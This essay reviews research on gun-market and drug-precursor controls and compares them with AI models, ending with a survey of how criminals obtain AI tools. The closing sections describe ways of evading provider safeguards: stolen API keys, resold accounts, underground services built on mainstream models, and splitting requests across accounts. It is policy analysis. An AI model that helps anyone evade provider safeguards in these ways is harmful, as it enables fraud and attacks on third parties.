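In 2016 the US Bureau of Justice Statistics surveyed 24,848 state and federal prisoners. *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* (Alper and Glaze, 2019) reports that about 21% had a gun with them during the offence that put them in prison. Of these, 43% had got it on the street or the underground market, 25% from a relative, friend or other individual, about 10% from a retail source such as a gun shop or pawnshop, and 6% by theft. Most of the rest had found the gun at the scene or said someone else brought it.

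The survey's figures imply that roughly one in seven of the armed prisoners serving time for homicide got their gun from a retail source, compared with about one in 25 of the armed robbers.

Even fewer of the inmates interviewed in Chicago had bought their guns from stores. In autumn 2013, researchers spoke to 99 inmates of the Cook County Jail, whom the sheriff had selected for their involvement with guns and gangs. *Observations on Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, 2015) puts the share of guns from stores at about 3% for Chicago gang members and jail inmates, compared with 60% for the general public.

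*Results of the Chicago Inmate Survey of Gun Access and Use* (Cook, Pollack and White, 2018) describes a follow-up survey based on interviews with 221 men from Chicago in Illinois prisons. The city's police had arrested them 16 times on average. At least 84% were ineligible for the licence that Illinois requires of gun owners, usually because they had a felony conviction or were under 21, so they could not have bought a gun lawfully. Fewer than 1% reported buying a gun from a store.

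These men were unusually active criminals, and the figure is lower for a broader group. A study by Braga and Cook, cited by Cook and Pollack (2017) in *The Underground Gun Market*, found that 13% of people arrested for gun violence or related offences were too young to own a gun, and 63% of the others had a criminal record or another visible disqualification. Together, these groups made up about 68% of those arrested, so nearly a third might have passed a background check.

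### Two readings of the same figures

Gun-rights groups see these surveys as proof that checks on shops miss criminals. NRA-ILA's *Study* (2015), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, cites the jail interviews as more evidence that criminals do not use legal markets. Keane's *Inmate Survey* (2019), written for the gun industry's trade association, makes a similar argument from the prison survey and adds that the share of criminals' guns that come from retailers has fallen by 10 percentage points.

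Economists who study gun policy tend to draw the opposite conclusion. If most gun owners use shops and most criminals don't, something may be keeping criminals out. Vital City's June 2025 article *The Case Against Futility* argues that the small share of criminals who buy from shops suggests even weakly enforced rules affect which suppliers dangerous people can use. On this view, the checks push them into a market where guns are harder to get. The fall that Keane reports would then be a sign that the checks are working.

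The surveys can't settle this because they include only people who got a gun. Suppose, with invented figures, that without checks 100 dangerous people would get guns, 60 from shops and 40 on the street. Checks then stop all of them from buying in shops. If all 60 shop customers buy on the street instead, there are still 100 armed offenders. If only 20 do and the other 40 give up, there are 60. In both cases, a survey of armed offenders would find that all of them bought on the street.

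The surveys also record only the last step in a gun's history. According to *Whose guns are stolen*, nearly every gun in the United States is first sold lawfully by a licensed dealer, and guns often first enter the illicit market through theft, even if few criminals steal their own. Rules on dealers or storage could therefore reduce the supply to criminals who say they got their guns from friends.

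The economists' reading also has a weakness, because criminals might prefer to get guns from friends rather than shops even if nobody checked buyers. A friend is nearby and keeps no records. So the low retail share doesn't show how much of criminals' avoidance of shops is due to the checks.

### Buying a gun on Chicago's South Side

Better evidence comes from people who tried to buy guns. For *Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, Ludwig and colleagues, 2007), Sudhir Venkatesh interviewed several hundred people in a poor part of Chicago's South Side, including gang members, thieves, gun suppliers and brokers. Sceptics of gun control had said that buying a gun in such markets was quick and easy. One Chicago gang member told a reporter in 1992 that getting a gun was like using a drive-through restaurant.

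Venkatesh found a slower market. Young men outside the gangs had paid $250 to $400 for mostly low-quality guns, while websites listed most pistols by the same manufacturers for $50 to $100. Local brokers charged $30 to $50 to arrange a sale and reported that 30% to 40% of their attempts failed, sometimes because the supplier had no gun, the parties couldn't agree on a place to meet, or the broker suspected that the customer was an undercover police officer. Of 17 people who stole regularly for a living, only one expected to find a gun in less than a week.

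Ammunition was even harder to get. One young man paid $50 for ten bullets when the same money bought 500 in a legal shop. Waits of one to four weeks were not unusual, and a professional thief said he left his gun unloaded for small jobs to save bullets for bigger ones.

Cook, Ludwig and colleagues attribute these costs to the trade being illegal and having few buyers and sellers. They estimate that there were about 1,400 gun sales a year in the area, compared with at least 200,000 cocaine sales. A cocaine dealer can build a reputation with regular customers, but someone who buys a gun may not need another for a long time. Gun buyers and sellers can't advertise, and either might rob the other. With so few traders, it takes longer to find one whom somebody can vouch for.

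Drug gangs could have sold guns too, since they already knew most of the likely customers. They mostly chose not to, because the police cracked down on gangs they linked to guns, which threatened the more profitable drug trade. Gun enforcement worked partly because the gangs had this other business to protect.

Chicago had also banned most handguns in 1982, but Cook, Ludwig and colleagues don't credit the ban. They estimate gun ownership from the share of suicides that involved a gun. After the ban, this share fell by 4.3 percentage points in Cook County, which includes Chicago, but by 8.8 points in the neighbouring counties, where the ban didn't apply. They think the low rate of gun ownership, which predated the ban, and the police's emphasis on guns mattered more. This partly supports the futility argument, because a sweeping prohibition seems to have added little. The evidence isn't conclusive,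 since the ban could have made owners less willing to resell their guns or kept dealers out of the worst neighbourhoods.

Trouble getting a gun matters for public safety only if it leads to fewer gun crimes. Among the 200 largest American counties, those with a gun ownership measure 10 points higher had a share of homicides committed with guns that was about 3.5 points higher. When the researchers followed the same counties over time, the difference shrank to about 1.6 points for homicide. For robbery it was only about 0.4 points, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, not proof of cause and effect. Longer sentences for gun crimes may also be part of the reason many criminals go unarmed.

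### Insiders and outsiders

Prices look lower in the later prison survey, where the men who had bought a gun paid a median of $200 and described over half the guns as new or "like new". Cook, Pollack and White call these prices quite low and suggest that people who trade with acquaintances don't feel much legal risk. About half the armed men carried their guns all the time, although many were well informed about the penalties.

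How hard it is to get a gun therefore depends heavily on whom the buyer knows. Most of the 2016 respondents had friends who could supply them, and only 15% of those looking for a gun said it took more than a month. People without such friends had a harder time. Among people arrested in Chicago in 1996 and 1997 who had never owned a gun but thought they might want one, 61% expected that getting one would take more than a week. Some of the young men Venkatesh met had joined a gang, or stayed in one, to keep their access to guns. The 2016 survey, however, found no sign that men who said they belonged to a gang got guns more easily than the others.

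Even well-connected offenders need new guns. According to *The Last Link* (2019), an analysis of the same prison survey, the median time between getting a gun and committing the crime was two months, and 42% of the gun-involved respondents had no gun six months before their arrest. People lose guns, lend them to friends who don't return them, or sell them for cash.

This weakens an argument that Huemer and others make from the size of the American gun stock. There may be 270 million guns in private hands, but most never reach a criminal. Cook and Pollack argue that the flow of guns matters more than the stock. If the police could stop every transaction that arms young people, gang members and others who may not own a gun, they expect that gun violence would fall to a fraction of its level within six months. No police force could do this, but the thought experiment shows why a large stock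 doesn't by itself make controls futile.

### Guns that cross state lines

In *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities*, Knight (2011) examined federal data on guns that police recovered in 2009 and traced to the state where they were first sold. He found that guns tended to move from states with weak laws to states with strict ones, especially when the two were close together. This suggests that rules on dealers affect criminals' supply, since traffickers would otherwise have no reason to prefer states with lax rules.

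One trafficker reported buying guns in Virginia for $150 to $200 and selling them in New York for $500 to $600. This partly supports both sides, since New York's laws did not keep the guns out, but buyers there paid around three times the Virginia price. Some of that difference covered the trafficker's trouble and risk.

Knight also found that criminals were more likely to have guns in states exposed to weak laws nearby. This finding is less certain than the one about where guns travel because it relies on a rough measure of criminal possession and several extra assumptions. If it is right, lax rules in one state add to the supply in another, and a legislature that looks only at crime within its own borders will underestimate what its rules accomplish.

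Traffickers also respond to individual rules. When Virginia limited customers to one handgun a month, it became a much less important source of guns for Massachusetts and other states with strict gun laws. Cook and Pollack warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the traffickers may have found another state to buy from.

### Permits and background checks

The most direct evidence comes from places that changed their rules. Until 2007, Missouri required anyone buying a handgun to get a permit first. After the state repealed that law, its murder rate rose. Daniel Webster of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues estimated that the repeal was associated with 55 to 63 additional murders a year from 2008 to 2012, as The Washington Times (2014) reported.

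A state's murder rate can rise for many reasons, so it helps to know whether criminals' supply of guns also changed. Li, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Examining a Hypothesized Causal Chain for the Effects of the 2007 Repeal*, point out that the case for blaming the repeal would be stronger if murders rose because violent people could get guns more easily. Records of recovered guns fit that explanation. Webster's study found a large increase both in guns diverted to criminals and in Missouri guns recovered in neighbouring states that had kept their permit laws. Vital City's article reports that guns passed from dealers to criminals faster after the repeal, probably because barred buyers could more easily lie to a dealer or send someone else to buy for them.

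If this explanation is right, the old law worked on the dealers and on the friends who might have bought for somebody else.

Background checks have a weaker record. Knight cites a study by Ludwig and Cook, who compared states where the 1994 federal checks were new with states that already had checks, and found little or no effect on homicide. California extended checks to private sales at the same time as it banned gun ownership by people convicted of violent misdemeanours. According to the review *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, one evaluation compared California with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier trends were similar, and found no change in gun homicides or suicides.

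These results count against claims that background checks have large effects, but they don't show that checks have no effect. Ludwig and Cook's comparison may have been imperfect because guns cross state lines. Cook and Braga found that far fewer guns reached Chicago from states where the checks were new, and Illinois already had them. If the federal law made guns scarcer in both groups of states, comparing the two would understate its effect. But traffickers may have replaced those guns with others from elsewhere, in which case the law had less effect.

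A small effect is hard to see in a state's total violent crime. *Research needs related to firearm rights restoration* cites a study by Wintemute and colleagues in which refusing gun purchases to people with a disqualifying conviction reduced their risk of later violent crime by 25%. If, for illustration, such people committed 4% of a state's violent crime, a 25% reduction among them would lower the total by only 1%, which ordinary year-to-year changes could easily hide. People who try to buy from a shop despite a conviction may also be less determined, or have fewer illegal contacts, than those who go straight to street sellers.

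The research organisation RAND has reviewed this literature since 2018. Its ratings depend on the quality and consistency of the studies, so a policy can get a low rating because nobody has tested it well. In RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), background checks on private sales were among the policies with "moderate" evidence, the second-highest rating. In the fifth and latest edition, released in January and covering 207 studies, RAND (2026) is more confident than before that permit laws may reduce both gun homicides and homicides overall. This finding is still tentative, but the result for all homicides suggests that killers did not simply change weapons.

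RAND gave its highest rating, "supportive", to the evidence that child-access laws reduce gun homicides and self-injuries among young people. These laws make adults responsible for keeping guns away from children. If a gun is in a locked cabinet, it hardly matters whether the child is willing to obey the law.

When guns at home are not locked away, a child can easily take one instead of buying one. *The only friend I had was my gun*, a study of school shootings, found that only one of 11 shooters between 1960 and 1992 got his gun from home. Of the 24 shooters between 1993 and 2005, when federal law was tighter, only two had obtained their guns legally, and the study concludes that access had moved to the home. School shootings did not decline during the 1994–2004 federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons. The numbers are small, and the ban left most handguns on sale, so we can't credit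 the law with the whole change. But the study does show that controls on sales can achieve little when the offender already lives with a gun.

### Ghost-gun kits

In the past decade, criminals in states with strict gun laws gained a new source of guns that bypassed dealers. These were ghost guns, which are privately made firearms, usually without serial numbers. People with the right machines and skills had long been able to make guns at home, but better machine tools and 3D printers raised fears that many more would be able to do it.

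Some did, but Vital City's article attributes the surge in ghost guns between 2015 and 2022 mainly to companies that sold easy-to-assemble kits, above all Polymer80. Federal regulators did not initially treat the kits as firearms, so the companies could mail them to customers in any state without a background check. California, which has comparatively strict rules on ordinary gun sales, led the country in ghost guns.

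The first half of this episode supports the futility argument. The state controlled lawful gun sales, a convenient unregulated source appeared, and criminals used it. The growth also suggests that California's existing controls had been an obstacle for some people, who would otherwise have had less reason to assemble a gun from a kit.

In 2022 the federal firearms agency, the ATF, changed its position and required sellers to send ghost gun kits to licensed dealers, who had to check the buyer. Ghost guns' share of the guns that California police recovered had been growing rapidly, but it abruptly stopped growing that year. In 2023 their share fell in New York City, Philadelphia and Baltimore.

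The timing is good evidence that the rule mattered, although state laws and lawsuits against kit sellers may have contributed. The fall in violence of all kinds from 2022 doesn't easily explain the change, because a general fall in crime would reduce the number of ghost guns without necessarily reducing their share. However, the share doesn't show whether fewer criminals were armed, since someone who could no longer order a kit might have bought an ordinary pistol from a friend.

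The ATF could close the kit route without stopping home manufacture. The machines and instructions were still available, but evidently too few kit buyers started making gun parts from scratch to keep the growth going. Many of them had probably wanted a gun that was easy to get and had no particular interest in making one.

The Supreme Court has upheld the rule, but Vital City reported in June 2025 that it was unclear whether the Trump administration would push to rescind it. A repeal would provide a second test, because ghost guns should become more common again if the rule had been limiting their numbers.

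### Where guns resemble AI models

Ghost-gun kits are the closest parallel to AI in this evidence. They let almost anyone do something that had previously taken skill, as nudification apps do. A rule against the packaged product may therefore reduce harm even when the raw materials stay available. Unlike open-weight models, however, the kits had to be made in a factory and sent by post, so regulators could find the company and redirect the parcels.

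Police can also make guns scarcer by confiscating them. Chicago police confiscated more than 10,000 a year between 1999 and 2003, and somebody had to replace each one. By contrast, a fraudster who loses his copy of an open-weight model can download another the same day.

Guns can be traced, though imperfectly. Federal agents identified the first buyer of about 54% of the guns that Chicago police sent them over roughly the same period, but not the later owners. *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery* (Robinson, McCort and colleagues, 2024) linked more than five million handgun transactions in California to police records and found that 0.80% of the handguns later turned up in crimes. No such study is possible for open-weight models, because nobody registers who downloads them and a scam message rarely shows which model wrote it.

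Hosted models are easier to control than guns because their providers can see every use and cut off a customer's access. A gun dealer cannot monitor or disable a gun after selling it.

The difficulties that Venkatesh documented for gun buyers in Chicago arose because the trade was illegal and had few participants. Most open-weight models are legal to own, and people openly recommend them and help each other install them. Traffickers preferred to buy guns in nearby states because transport is expensive and risky, but people can download a model file from another continent as easily as from next door. The Chicago findings therefore have little bearing on lawful open-weight models. They are more relevant to products that suppliers can't sell openly, such as rented accounts with verified access, where a buyer has to find a seller and trust him.

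Criminals also need suppliers less often for AI models than for guns. The men in the Chicago survey had usually got their guns only recently, which gave the police repeated chances to interfere with the supply. A scammer who has downloaded a model good enough for his messages needs another only if he wants to do something the first can't. A limit on future releases would therefore mainly affect offenders whose crimes depend on better models.

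## What precursor-chemical controls do to illicit producers

Methamphetamine producers use up their ingredients with every batch and have to buy more, whereas a robber can use the same gun for months. Governments try to exploit this by controlling precursors, the chemicals that become part of a finished drug. Many also control "essential chemicals", which producers need but don't end up in the drug, and researchers usually study both kinds of rule together. Most of these chemicals have lawful uses. Pseudoephedrine, the best-known methamphetamine precursor, is a decongestant in cold medicines.

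Wholesale controls apply to companies that make, import or distribute chemicals in bulk. An American law that took effect in 1989 required them to keep records of their sales, report questionable orders and give notice of large imports and exports, which officials could then stop. Retail controls limit how much medicine one person can buy from shops, and usually require the shop to keep it behind the counter, check the buyer's identity and record the sale. A few places require a doctor's prescription.

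### The record of 37 interventions

Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions, most of them American and aimed at methamphetamine. They judged 23 ineffective and 14 effective. The effective ones were five of the ten wholesale rules, seven of the 25 retail rules, and both cases in which the authorities shut down companies that were diverting chemicals to drug makers.

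The count of successes overstates how well retail rules worked. Four of the seven were American state rules that reduced the number of illegal laboratories, but where researchers also measured the drug's price, it hardly changed.

Giommoni and colleagues found three reasons for failure. One was that some rules covered chemicals that producers weren't using. In 2005, for example, the United States began to control mixtures containing a chemical used to make heroin, but heroin producers typically used the pure chemical, which the 1989 law already covered. The new rule had no visible effect, although it may have kept producers from switching to mixtures.

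Other rules mainly affected small producers. A limit on cold tablet sales seriously hinders someone who makes methamphetamine at home, but large producers don't buy their ingredients from pharmacies.

In other cases, producers found new suppliers or lost their market to competitors abroad. When the Czech Republic tightened its retail rules in 2009, arrests and hospital admissions for methamphetamine poisoning didn't fall. The study's explanation is that more organised groups took over the trade and got their ingredients from neighbouring countries with weaker rules.

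### The 1995 supplier shutdown

In the early 1990s, much of the American methamphetamine trade depended on a few chemical suppliers. A new federal law let the Drug Enforcement Administration revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995, the agency shut down two suppliers that seem to have provided more than half of the precursors used nationally, according to *Drugs and Crime in the US* (D'Este 2015).

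*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, admissions for drug treatment fell by 35%, and methamphetamine use among arrestees fell by 55%. Many of these arrestees had already broken the law, and they cut back because the drug had become weaker, more expensive and harder to find. Nothing suggests that they had become more law-abiding.

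Most of these changes didn't last. The price returned to its previous level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests were close to their previous levels within 18 months.

Even so, a temporary shortage can prevent a lot of harm. *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (Reuter and Caulkins, 2003) points out that the benefit depends on the total effect over time, not on the size of the initial drop. If hospital admissions fell by half at once and then rose steadily back to normal over 18 months, the shortage would have prevented as many admissions as normally occur in four and a half months.

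Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the success to how few companies supplied the ingredients. In a passage quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, they warned that the success might be difficult to repeat with drugs whose supply was less centralised. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* reports that only nine factories in the world made ephedrine and pseudoephedrine.

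Mexico had a similar success in 2007, when authorities closed a pharmaceutical company they suspected of importing pseudoephedrine illegally. Giommoni and colleagues report that methamphetamine treatment admissions then fell by 56% in Mexico, and the number of Americans who said they had used the drug in the past year fell by 35%. When Mexico banned pseudoephedrine for nearly all purposes a year later, Mexican treatment admissions fell by only 15%, and the studies found no effect in the United States. The ban may have added little because the closure had already removed the most important source.

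### Retail limits and Mexican supply

By the early 2000s many small American producers were making methamphetamine from cold medicines bought in shops. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of these medicines, and a federal law then extended similar rules to the whole country. In *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?* (2014), Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg compared states that acted at different times and estimated that the restrictions cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%.

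In a 2013 working paper, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg estimated that the number of laboratories able to make less than two ounces at a time fell by about 32%, and the number able to make two to eight ounces fell by 54%. The estimated 22% fall in larger laboratories could have been due to chance. These figures count only laboratories that came to police attention. Some police forces visited people whose names kept appearing in shops' logbooks, so they may have been finding a larger share of laboratories than before. If so, the true fall was bigger.

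The controls seem to have had little effect on drug users. The estimated change in the price of a gram of methamphetamine, which had cost $49, ranged from a fall of about $2 to a rise of about $3. Workplace drug tests showed no change in methamphetamine use and were precise enough to rule out a change of more than about 10%. Hospital tests also showed no significant change, though they were less precise.

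Part of the explanation is that these laboratories didn't supply much of the market. Dobkin and colleagues estimate that the restrictions cut a state's production capacity by about 26%, and the DEA thought that small and medium-sized domestic laboratories made about 35% of the methamphetamine Americans used. Multiplying these figures suggests that the country would have lost only about 9% of its supply even if nobody had replaced it.

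Imports from Mexico replaced some US methamphetamine production after the controls. *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets* (Freylejer and Orr, 2023), as summarised by Giommoni and colleagues, estimates that the controls more than doubled the cost of making the drug in the United States. It also estimates that imports' share of the market then rose from around 60% to between 75% and 85% near the Mexican border, and from 40% to between 60% and 75% in the areas farthest away. This shift to imports prevented an estimated 62% to 83% of the price rise that the controls would otherwise have caused.

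The retail limits were therefore a real obstacle to the people they affected, but they had little effect on methamphetamine use because a competitor outside the law's reach could supply the same customers.

Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a prescription. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015) compared the state with a weighted mix of other places with similar trends before the law. Over the next two years, police seized 766 small laboratories in Mississippi, compared with about 3,400 expected without the law, so it seems to have cut the number by 77%. The law had no detectable effect on the price of methamphetamine, and by then about 80% of the American supply came from Mexico.

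### The cost to people with colds

Reducing the number of laboratories is worthwhile even if drug use stays the same, because home producers poison the ground, start fires and injure themselves and others. But everyone who buys the medicine has to put up with the restrictions. *Congress Restricted Access to Allergy Pills*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, complains that the federal law caused inconvenience and discomfort for millions of people with colds and allergies while production moved to large Mexican traffickers. It notes that methamphetamine later reached its highest purity and lowest price since 2005, the year before the federal limits took effect.

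The complaint about drug supply fits the research well, but nobody seems to have measured the burden properly. Dobkin and colleagues wrote in 2013 that researchers had not yet fully characterised it.

By a rough calculation, even a small burden on buyers could outweigh the benefits of retail limits. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that methamphetamine laboratories caused $29 million in clean-up and environmental costs in 2005 and $32 million in injuries and deaths. If retail limits cut these costs by 36%, matching the fall in the number of laboratories, they saved about $22 million a year. With an illustrative 20 million buyers a year, the limits would be worthwhile only if they cost each buyer less than about $1.10 a year in time and discomfort, and even less once pharmacies' expenses are included. A prescription rule that sends people to a doctor could easily cost each buyer more.

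The burden also lasts longer than the effect on drug use. *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, an overview of this research, concludes that the controls were probably cost-effective at first. Producers then adapted, but buyers of cold medicine still faced the same restrictions, and the continuing burden on them may have offset the early gains.

Wholesale rules don't require people buying cold medicine to show identification, but chemical companies have to keep records and may lose sales. The companies can pass the cost on to customers.

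### Crime after the retail limits

Restrictions on ingredients could also push people into other crimes. D'Este (2021), in *Breaking the Crystal Methamphetamine Economy*, found that property and violent crime rose by around 3% to 4% for up to seven months after the limits on cold medicines. The evidence was stronger in counties that had previously had laboratories. Perhaps some people who had made their living producing the drug turned to theft.

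In a preliminary 2015 draft, D'Este had found the opposite, that the same restrictions reduced property and violent crime by 8% to 16%. Such a large reversal suggests that the result depends heavily on how the researcher sets up the comparison. Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial reduction in property or violent crime after the much larger shock of 1995.

Short-run and long-run effects may also differ. *Dual-Edged Benefits of Drug Policing*, a study of a 2001 heroin shortage in Australia, found that crime rose by 8.4% in the first month, then slowly declined and was about 23% lower by 2019. No precursor rule caused that shortage, so the study shows only that an early rise in crime need not last. There is less reason to expect a later benefit when the shortage itself doesn't last, as with the American retail limits.

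### Cocaine and the 2006 permanganate rule

Cocaine producers need an oxidising agent, and the 1989 law controlled the usual one, potassium permanganate. In the early 2000s American production and exports of a close substitute, sodium permanganate, rose sharply. In December 2006 the United States put the substitute under wholesale controls too.

The studies that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed report an unusually lasting change. Cocaine's price doubled and its purity fell by 35%. The number of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%, with little or no recovery over the following eight years. If the rule caused all this, requiring some paperwork from chemical distributors had a larger effect than most drug enforcement has had, without sending anybody to prison.

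Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, questions the studies' assumption that the rule affected street prices and purity almost immediately, since cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the coca fields to American streets. Dealers might have raised prices as soon as they heard of trouble in Colombia, but it is hard to see why the cocaine already on its way would have become less pure.

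Colombia also changed its drug strategy in 2006, when a new defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, gave less priority to destroying coca plants and more to intercepting cocaine and closing laboratories. Over the next three years cocaine seizures rose by 60% and laboratory closures by 26%. The change in strategy alone could explain part of the shortage.

Giommoni and colleagues suggest checking whether other countries had a cocaine shortage at the same time. Every country that uses cocaine gets it from South America, so if the chemical rule caused the shortage, the others should have had one too.

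### Doubts about cause and effect

James Cunningham and his team led twelve of the 26 studies, including those on cocaine's price and the number of users. (Scott Cunningham, who studied Mississippi, is a different researcher.) These studies used similar statistical methods, so a weakness in the method could affect many of the results. Giommoni also finds inconsistencies between the studies. Two date the start of Mexico's restrictions to November 2005, while a third uses January 2005, when Mexico had only decided to tighten its controls. After three closely spaced Canadian rules, methamphetamine purity in the United States rose twice and then fell, which is difficult to explain.

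Reuter and Caulkins had raised similar doubts in 2003 about an early study by Cunningham and Liu, which found that hospital admissions involving methamphetamine fell sharply after federal rules in 1989, 1995 and 1997. Reuter and Caulkins compared this finding with national counts of emergency-department visits in which staff mentioned methamphetamine or other drugs.

| Federal rule | Change in methamphetamine mentions | Change in mentions of other drugs |
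|---|---|---|
| 1989 | −40% | −25% |
| 1995 | −31% | +6% |
| 1997 | −33% | +4% |

In 1989, use of other drugs fell too, including marijuana, which the rule can't have affected. The United States and Colombia had just begun a major campaign against cocaine traffickers, and something connected with it may also have reduced methamphetamine use. The comparison gives much stronger evidence that the rules worked in 1995 and 1997, when only methamphetamine use fell.

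Other data were less consistent. Drug tests of people arrested in five western cities showed a substantial fall in methamphetamine use after the 1995 rule, but after the 1997 rule use fell in only one of them. The national price series that Reuter and Caulkins consulted showed no rise in 1995, whereas Dobkin and Nicosia found that prices tripled that year. A quarterly average might hide a spike that lasted less than four months, but the disagreement is also a reason to be cautious about the quality of drug-price data.

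Giommoni finds the results for the American rules of the 1990s convincing, partly because Dobkin and Nicosia independently reached similar conclusions. The evidence on cocaine is weaker, though the reported effects are larger and last longer.

### Fentanyl since 2023

None of the 26 studies concerns fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most recent American overdose deaths, and the latest rule they cover dates from 2010. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) report that deaths from synthetic opioids peaked at 76,000 in 2023 and that the annual rate had fallen by more than a third by the end of 2024. They argue that fentanyl became scarcer, probably because of restrictions on precursors and possibly because of action by the Chinese government.

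Canada provides some of the best evidence for this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Canada's drug policy puts more emphasis on public health, but that its traffickers also buy precursors from China and deaths there began to fall at around the same time. It is hard to think of a domestic policy that would explain both declines.

Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* notes that people have also attributed the drop to services for drug users and to the fact that many of those at highest risk had already died. The second explanation could apply to both countries at once. NSDPI's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026) finds that the volume of precursor shipments has stayed broadly stable since 2020, while the routes, companies and types of chemical have changed a great deal. This doesn't rule out a shortage of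 particular ingredients, but it suggests that traffickers were adapting.

If precursor controls did cause the decline, they have already worked for longer than they usually did against methamphetamine. The researchers don't know how long the decline will continue, according to the University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop*.

### Explosives precursors

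The European Union also controls chemicals that people could use to make explosives at home. Under a 2019 regulation, which has applied since February 2021, members of the public can't buy certain chemicals above set concentrations unless their country gives them a licence. Sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

When EU legislators adopted these rules, they said the 2013 version had helped reduce the threat. That judgement would be difficult to test, because bomb attacks are so rare that a country could go years without one whether or not the rules worked. A bomber may also need only one purchase, which gives sellers fewer chances to stop him than they have with a drug producer who buys repeatedly. The reporting duty partly makes up for this, because one report can lead the police to him before he does any harm.

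### Where chemicals resemble AI models

Precursor chemicals are more like hosted models than open-weight ones. A drug producer needs a supplier for every batch, and a user of a hosted model needs the provider for every request, so the supplier or provider can cut off a customer long after the first sale. The 1995 shutdown worked because producers ran out of ingredients, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it without the developer.

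Computing power is a partial exception. A large open-weight model needs expensive hardware, which many users rent by the hour. The rental company therefore resembles a chemical supplier more than the developer does, although it could not control small models that run on an ordinary laptop.

The 1995 shutdown also worked partly because two suppliers had more than half the market. A few companies run the most capable hosted models, so a rule that applied to all of them could have a similarly large effect at first. How long the effect lasted would depend on how soon offenders could get equally good models elsewhere. Even 18 months would give software companies some time to fix flaws.

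The drug evidence favours duties on a few large suppliers over checks on every customer, but this may not hold for all AI crimes. When a home laboratory closed, its customers bought Mexican methamphetamine instead. If a pupil gives up on making a fake nude picture of a classmate, no other supplier makes it in his place. Checks that stop only amateurs may therefore prevent more harm with AI than they did with methamphetamine, at least for crimes that don't serve a market.

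Customer checks in both fields can miss activity that is split into small pieces. Organised groups got round the limits on cold medicine by sending many people to each buy a legal amount. Some American states responded by recording pseudoephedrine sales in a shared database. A fraudster can similarly spread his requests over several accounts and AI companies so that no company sees the whole pattern. AI companies could also share information about suspicious accounts, though this would somewhat reduce their customers' privacy.

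Lists of forbidden items also go out of date. Giommoni and colleagues describe "designer precursors", chemicals that producers create to avoid the rules and that often have no lawful use. If an AI rule named particular models, a developer could similarly evade it by altering a model slightly and publishing it under another name. The EU's nudification ban avoids this problem because it defines the forbidden product by what it does.

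## How criminals obtain AI tools and what safeguards change

How much a rule on AI companies hinders a criminal depends on how he gets his AI model. He has four main options:

- He can open an ordinary account with a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, perhaps under a false name.
- He can buy access from an unauthorised reseller, or use a stolen account or API key. An API key is a code that lets software use a hosted model and charges the key's owner.
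- He can subscribe to an underground service, a chatbot whose sellers advertise it to criminals. Some of these have turned out to be mainstream models under another name.
- He can download an open-weight model and run it himself, on his own computer or a rented one.

Unless he runs the model himself, there is usually a company somewhere that could refuse his requests or cut him off.

### How many criminals use each route

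Nobody knows reliably how many criminals use AI tools, because AI companies know how many accounts they close for misuse but not how many they miss. Mainstream models seem to be the most popular among criminals. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, from July 2026, Aaron Walton of Expel, which sells protection against hackers, says they are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models. Running an open model takes a lot of expertise and computing power.

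Resold access is a large business, but the best figures on it are about companies rather than ordinary criminals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, links a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts to Moonshot and a pool of nearly 5,000 to Alibaba. Anthropic says the two Chinese technology companies were using Claude's answers to train their own models. Fraudsters buy from resellers too, including a Chinese app studio that used resold access to run more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people.

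Anthropic also describes criminals who used stolen keys. A French-speaking hacktivist relied only on stolen keys during a month of attacks on European political parties and media organisations. An extortion group took a key from one victim and used it against other organisations for about three weeks. A stolen key saves the thief money and hides him, because his requests appear under the owner's name. SecurityBrief US reports that Google found a variation in which an intruder switched on AI services inside a victim's cloud account and tried to get more computing hardware for them. These cases show that the method works, but not how common it is.

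Google investigated an underground service called Xanthorox for the February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Its sellers described it as a custom-built AI that ran on their own machines and could write malicious software, but it relied on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. Google closed the accounts it found behind the service. A rule on mainstream providers can therefore affect people who think they have left the mainstream market.

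Buyers also risk being cheated. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' Anthropic logins. Buyers have trouble knowing which illicit sellers to trust, as gun buyers in Chicago do.

### A study of cybercrime forums

The most detailed study of how criminals use AI is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), by Hughes, Collier and Thomas, from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. They searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words connected with AI, and found 97,895 discussion threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. The search words included "model" and "prompt", so many of these threads probably had little to do with AI.

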